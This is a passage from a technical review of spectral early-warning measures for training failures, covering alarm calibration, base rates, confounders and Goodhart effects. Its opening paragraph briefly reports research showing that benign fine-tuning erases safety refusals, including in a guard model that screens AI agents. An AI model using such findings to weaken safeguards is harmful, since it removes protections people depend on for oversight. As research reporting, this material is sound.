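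Hsiung, Pang and colleagues look for the cause in the data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* examines how similar the original safety data are to the fine-tuning data. The problem extends beyond chat models. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that Granite Guardian, a model that screens the inputs and outputs of AI agents, went from refusing 85% of the time to never refusing after fine-tuning on harmless data.

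### Resistor networks that learn

Some physical systems can also learn, and their stiff directions correspond to physical components. In a trainable resistor network, training adjusts the resistors' conductances so that given input voltages produce the desired output voltages.

The simplest example has two resistors in series across a one-volt battery, with the output taken between them. If their conductances are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the output is $k_1/(k_1+k_2)$. Suppose training has set both conductances to 1 to produce half a volt, and a third resistor connects the battery's terminals directly.

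| Change | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 V |
| Raise $k_1$ by 10% | 0.524 V |
| Raise $k_1$ and $k_2$ by 10% | 0.500 V |
| Raise the third conductance tenfold | 0.500 V |

When the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, 1/8. Moving along its eigenvector raises $k_1$ and lowers $k_2$ by the same amount, and leaves the third resistor unchanged. This stiff direction shows which two resistors affect the output and that only their ratio matters.

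*Microscopic Imprints of Learned Solutions in Tunable Networks* (Guzman, Martins and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find such components by measurement. An experimenter sends a unit of current into one node, records the voltage drop across a chosen resistor, and repeats this for every node. The sum of the squared drops measures that resistor's tuning susceptibility. In simulated networks of 300 nodes, resistors with high susceptibility tended to be important to the task.

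The method is appealing because it doesn't require knowing what the network learned, but this also limits it. An output's sensitivity to a resistor is proportional to the product of two voltage drops across that resistor, one caused by the task's input currents and the other by a unit of current at the output node. A resistor can have a high susceptibility because of currents at other nodes and still be irrelevant to the task.

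The derivation assumes that the network has learned its task almost perfectly and settles by minimising a physical quantity, such as dissipated power in resistor networks or elastic energy in spring networks. It also covers networks of pipes with slow flow. The formula needs a slight change for springs because their nodes move in more than one dimension.

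## Testing whether a spectral warning predicts failure

Much of the evidence for spectral warnings comes from runs whose outcome the researchers already knew when they chose the layer, the measure or the alarm level. Anyone who has to rely on a warning needs a stricter test:

1. Define the failure, and how early a warning must come to count, before looking at any spectrum.
2. Set the alarm level on one group of runs and freeze it.
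3. Apply it to other runs, and record lead times, missed failures and false alarms.
4. Put cheap measures, such as the loss, the gradient norm and the largest activation, through the same steps.
5. Change the spectrum deliberately and see whether the failure changes.

### Defining the failure first

Not every loss spike is a failure. In *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, the developers flagged spikes by comparing the loss with its rolling median over roughly the last 1% of training. They let training continue after one narrow spike but rolled it back after a cluster of wide ones. A warning that predicts spikes may therefore be poor at predicting the ones that waste compute by forcing a rollback.

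The lead time can also depend on how failure is defined. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, damaged a small language model in three ways, one of which was training it on mathematics problems at eight times the normal step size. In those runs, the loss on held-out general text crossed its alarm level after 10 steps, and the spectral alarm went off after 20 to 60. The same loss took 190 to 220 steps to rise 0.30 above that of a healthy run. If that rise counts as the failure, the spectral alarm came more than 100 steps before it, but the loss alarm came earlier still.

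### Setting the alarm on other runs

Wang's design is a good model for the whole procedure. For each of three random seeds, Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B normally for 300 steps, then copied the checkpoint into one healthy branch and three damaged ones. All four branches therefore shared a history, and the damage began at a known step. Wang set the alarm levels for each seed using only the healthy branches of the other two seeds.

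The alarm followed five spectral measures, each in both directions, and accumulated small deviations. If $z_t$ is a measure's distance above its healthy mean in standard deviations, the running total for a rise is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5),$$

and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ passes its set level. A matching total tracks falls.

| Result | Spectral alarm | Loss alarm |
|---|---|---|
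| Damaged branches detected | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Steps from damage to alarm | 10 to 60 | 10 to 30 |
| Went off before the other | 1 | 6 |
| False alarms on unseen healthy branches | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The spectral alarm failed on healthy branches because the spectrum differed more between seeds than it varied over time within each seed. The alarm came before a change in the loss only once, by a single 10-step measurement interval. The kinds of damage tested were sudden and showed up in the loss almost at once, so the spectrum would have a better chance of warning early about a slow failure during which the loss stays steady.

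The alarm had to watch for rises in the rank of the activations as well as falls, because an alarm set only for falls would have rated the worst model as the healthiest. In separate 1,000-step runs, training on eight repeated examples left the loss 75% higher than in healthy training, but the rank was also higher. It was 878 against 813 when computed from the singular values of the centred activations, and 329 against 175 when computed from the covariance eigenvalues.

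Two healthy runs are far too few to set such an alarm. Establishing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of healthy runs would trigger it takes 59 healthy runs without a false alarm. Wang's alarm combined ten tests, checking five measures in two directions each. Keeping the overall false alarm rate below 5% by limiting each test separately means a limit of 0.5% per test, which takes 598 healthy runs without a false alarm to establish. Testing the combined alarm as a single rule takes only 59.

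The test runs also have to be independent of the calibration runs, and runs from the same hyperparameter sweep are closely related. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) forecast the rest of a training curve from its first 20%. A nearest-neighbour method had a skill score of 0.85 when it could learn from other runs in the same sweep and 0.57 when it couldn't, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than repeating the last value.

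### Beating the loss curve

Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, compared 21 warning rules on small transformers learning modular addition. They fixed each rule on one set of runs, then counted how many of 23 loss spikes it caught in new runs. A warning counted only if it came within the 500 steps before the spike.

| Measure | Spikes caught | False alarms per 10,000 steps |
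|---|---|---|
| Lowest recent loss | 23 | 2.3 |
| Roughness of the loss curve | 23 | 2.4 |
| Smallest gradient norm | 22 | 2.3 |
| Lowest attention entropy | 15 | 1.6 |
| Largest attention score | 4 | 1.7 |

The rule based on the largest attention score caught the fewest spikes of all 21 rules, although that score is closer than the loss to one proposed mechanism of failure. That mechanism may not cause this kind of spike. The test did not include the spectra of weights or curvature, but to be worth computing, they would have to improve on the loss, which is already in every training log. Even the best rules raised about one false alarm for every spike they caught.

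A measure that predicts failure less well than the loss curve may still improve predictions when combined with it. To test this, one can fit one predictor with easily computed measures alone and another with the new measure added, then compare them on held-out runs. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) made this comparison in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, using 23,788 training runs of image classifiers and a definition of failure fixed before they generated any data. Adding gradient noise and weight growth to loss and accuracy curves improved predictions in all six combinations of network and dataset, by amounts that ranged from negligible to substantial.

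Curvature has passed a similar test, though less decisively. In *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026), adding three curvature features to 19 ordinary ones raised the AUROC for detecting unstable runs from 0.918 (95% interval 0.707 to 0.996) to 0.977 (0.930 to 0.995) on programs not used for fitting. Only 4.4% of runs were unstable, and the second interval lies entirely within the first.

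### Base rates and the cost of stopping

An AUROC can look excellent while most warnings are wrong, because failures are rare. Suppose training has 1,000 monitoring intervals, of which 10 precede a failure. An alarm catches 9 of them and goes off wrongly in 5% of the other 990, which makes about 50 false alarms. Only 9 of the 59 warnings, or 15%, are right. If a share $\pi$ of intervals precede a failure, and the alarm has a catch rate $s$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of correct warnings is

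$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}.$$

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 15% |
| 1% | 10 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 90% |

The failure rate in the formula should be that of the runs being monitored. Naik and colleagues deliberately sampled many settings near the boundary between success and failure, so the share of correct warnings in their data would not apply to an ordinary project.

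At a false-alarm rate of 5% per interval, abandoning a large run at the first warning would be a serious mistake. If false alarms are independent, a healthy run has a 99.4% chance of triggering at least one within 100 intervals. Pausing to investigate is less drastic but can still lose more time than it saves. If each pause takes 2 hours and each caught failure saves 12, the 59 pauses take 118 hours and the 9 caught failures save 108. On a cluster of 10,000 processors, the false alarms alone would waste a million processor-hours. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, there would be only 19 pauses, which would take 38 hours and save the same 108.

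The first response to a warning should therefore take little time or compute, such as saving a checkpoint or making a more accurate measurement. If a second test also catches 90% of failures, has a 5% false-alarm rate and errs independently of the first, then about 77% of the warnings given by both tests are correct. Two measures computed from the same weights will rarely be that independent.

Real monitors are still far from this. Zhao and colleagues tried to distinguish 100 failing runs from 200 healthy ones, allowing one false alarm per five healthy runs. The best monitor caught 41% of the failing runs, excluding a rule based on the same quantity used to label many of the failures. A rule based on the gradient norm caught 30%. It saved 11% of the training budget per failing run and wasted 16% per healthy run. At those figures, stopping runs saves compute overall only if more than 59% of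 them would have failed.

Some errors come from the structure of the system, and more data won't remove them. As a system's leading eigenvalue nears the stability limit, the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and ecologists look for this slowing as an early sign of collapse. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed that the usual signs can be absent, depending on the direction of the eigenvectors. For example, if two independent quantities keep 99% and 50% of a disturbance at each step, someone who measures only the second will never see the slow recovery of the first. Conversely, Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show warning signs but never collapse.

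### Worst-case and random disturbances

A measure can also fail validation because the test measures something different. The spectral norm and the largest Hessian eigenvalue concern the most damaging direction, while ordinary noise comes from many directions. Limkumnerd worked out how the two cases are related for a system that receives a sudden push of size $B$ in a random direction $u$.

For each way of failing $b$ and each later time $t$, the linearised system has a response vector $r_b(t)$. It points in the direction that drives the system most effectively towards that failure, and its length is the effect of a unit push divided by the available margin. The push causes failure if $B\,r_b(t)\cdot u \ge 1$ for any $b$ and $t$. With

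$$g(u) = \max\left(0,\; \max_{b,t}\, r_b(t)\cdot u\right),$$

the probability of failure is the share of directions in which $g(u)$ exceeds $1/B$. The longest response vector, of length $G$, sets the smallest harmful push, $1/G$. But the probability depends on all the vectors, through the shape of the smallest convex region that contains them and the origin.

Two systems in a plane show the difference. The first has one response vector, $(1,0)$, and the second has four: $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. The smallest harmful push has size 1 in both systems.

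| Size of push | Failures with one vector | Failures with four vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1.15 | 16% | 66% |
| 1.42 | 25% | 100% |

Limkumnerd found a milder version of this effect in models of power grids. Two versions of a 39-node grid had different generator damping, and their line capacities were adjusted by about 1% so that the smallest push that could overload a line carried 28 kJ in both. At 135 kJ, 19.9% of random pushes overloaded a line in the weakly damped grid and 11.5% in the strongly damped one. Across two grids and two kinds of push, overloads were 1.4 to 2.1 times as frequent with weak damping. The most dangerous push overloads a line during the first swing, before damping has had time to act. Pushes in other directions can overload a line during later swings, which damping suppresses.

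The method takes little computation. It consists of computing the response vectors, drawing random directions, calculating the failure probabilities, and checking a few of them with full simulations. The simulations matter because two artificial networks with nearly the same linear predictions differed by up to 0.22 in their failure probability when the nonlinear terms were strong. Limkumnerd did not test neural networks, but the linear part of the method also applies to a classifier. Each rival class supplies one response vector, which is the gradient of its score minus the top score, divided by the gap between the two scores.

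The same distinction applies to weights. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) relates sharpness in the worst direction to the largest Hessian eigenvalue and average sharpness to the trace. A Hessian with one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest zero therefore has the same worst-case sharpness as a Hessian of the same size with a hundred eigenvalues of 100 and the rest zero, but a hundredth of the average sharpness.

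### Disturbing a training run on purpose

Causing failures is more direct than waiting for natural ones, which are slow to arrive and each have their own history. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (January 2026), Zhang, Yao and colleagues built StabilityBench, a system that disturbs training at a chosen moment and records whether it recovers. The study covered 4,400 runs, including undisturbed ones, of reinforcement-learning agents and GPT-2 models with 124 to 774 million parameters.

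| What they disturbed | Example |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Ten times the normal step size for 10 steps |
| Data | 5% of text tokens masked |
| Weights | One layer reset to random values |
| Learning signal | Signs of 10% of gradients flipped |

Collapse meant that performance fell more than two standard deviations below its earlier level and stayed there for 100 steps. On a simulated running task, the step-size spike permanently ruined training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, but training with two others, SAC and TD3, continued normally. All three had performed comparably before the spike, so good performance did not indicate robustness. Agents and models often recovered from early disturbances but not from late ones.

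Zhang and colleagues show more convincingly that they can cause failures than that they can predict them. Their monitor, trained on undisturbed runs, gave abnormal readings before performance collapsed. But they took these readings after the disturbance, so a large reading may only reflect a large disturbance, and they describe the ordering as retrospective. They also used a standard size for each disturbance. To measure fragility, they would need to disturb copies of the same checkpoint, each more strongly than the last, and record the smallest disturbance that causes collapse. They could then test whether a spectral measure taken before any disturbance predicts that threshold across checkpoints.

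Pairing the runs removes much of the noise. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) used the same initial weights and data order for the ordinary and controlled runs. It multiplied the gradients by 300 for 10 steps, starting at step 120, and repeated the test with 20 seeds. A disturbance this large is useful for testing recovery but provides little evidence about fragility under ordinary conditions.

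The final step uses the same pairing and changes the spectrum itself in one copy, for instance by shrinking the top singular value. A third copy should receive an equally large change that leaves that singular value alone. If both changes prevent the failure, the benefit may come from the size of the change.

### Confounders

Design choices can alter both the spectrum and the chance of failure, which makes the two correlate even if the spectrum has no effect.

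| Difference between runs | Effect on the spectrum |
|---|---|
| Width | Quadrupling the side of a square random matrix doubles its largest singular value |
| Depth | A gain of 1.02 per layer compounds to 1.27 over 12 layers and 2.59 over 48 |
| Batch size | Activation spectra differ even at equal loss |
| Optimiser | The curvature limit is $2/\eta$ for gradient descent and $38/\eta$ for Adam with common settings |
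| Batch normalisation | Multiplying the weights before it by 10 divides their curvature by 100 without changing the outputs |

Because of this last effect, *BN-invariant sharpness regularizes the training model to better generalization* (2021) calls the usual definition of sharpness ill-posed for networks with batch normalisation. The safest comparison is between failed and healthy runs that differ only in their random seed. If there are too few of these, one can at least compare runs within each design, since pooling designs can reverse a trend. One can also check whether the design settings alone predict failure as well as the spectral warning does.

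Choosing the best of many measures after seeing the results can make a useless measure look predictive, even without a confounder. If someone computes 100 useless features on 10 failed and 10 healthy runs, the best will typically have an AUROC of about 0.83 by chance. A spectrum offers at least that many features, since every layer has its own matrices and each matrix has several summaries. A study can avoid this problem by choosing the feature, the layer and the direction of the alarm on the calibration runs, and by reporting how many combinations it considered.

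### When the measure becomes the target

Even a validated measure may stop working once training optimises it. This is Goodhart's law, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses it with a simple model, $M = G + \xi$, in which the measure $M$ equals the true goal $G$ plus a discrepancy $\xi$. The problem is mild if the discrepancy is normally distributed, but if it has a heavy tail, the highest values of $M$ can come mostly from the discrepancy, and pursuing them can do harm.

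The clearest documented example involving fragility is CLEVER, the robustness score based on gradients at nearby points. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that masking a network's gradients can make it score as more robust than it is. Rounding the input has this effect. For example, the function $10 \times \mathrm{round}(x)$ has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but moving $x$ from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the output by 10. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER avoids some forms of masking because it uses the network's raw output scores and samples many points, but acknowledges that layers without a derivative remain a concern.

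Training has also changed spectral measures without a matching change in vulnerability. Adversarial training cut an image network's Fisher norm but left the network open to a different attack, and a penalty on a neural ODE's Lyapunov exponents barely moved the model's decision boundary.

Sharpness has been tested the longest, though mostly as a predictor of accuracy on new data rather than fragility. In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur and Cohen (2022) found that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that seeks flat regions, lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue at every batch size but did not improve accuracy at large ones. Too much dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, lowered both the eigenvalue and the accuracy.

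Sharpness can also rise while accuracy improves. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by more than 15% with data augmentation, with or without SAM, while two of the sharpness measures became about a hundred times larger. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* argues from a simple linear model that no sharpness measure can track accuracy for every distribution of data. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) suggests, based on another simple model, that minimising sharpness alone would generalise worse than minimising the size of the weights.

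A team that adds a spectral penalty to training needs a test that the penalty can't directly influence, such as how much noise, or how strong a gradient-free attack, it takes to make the network fail. The team also has to set a new alarm level using penalised runs, because the old level came from networks that weren't trained to keep the measure low.
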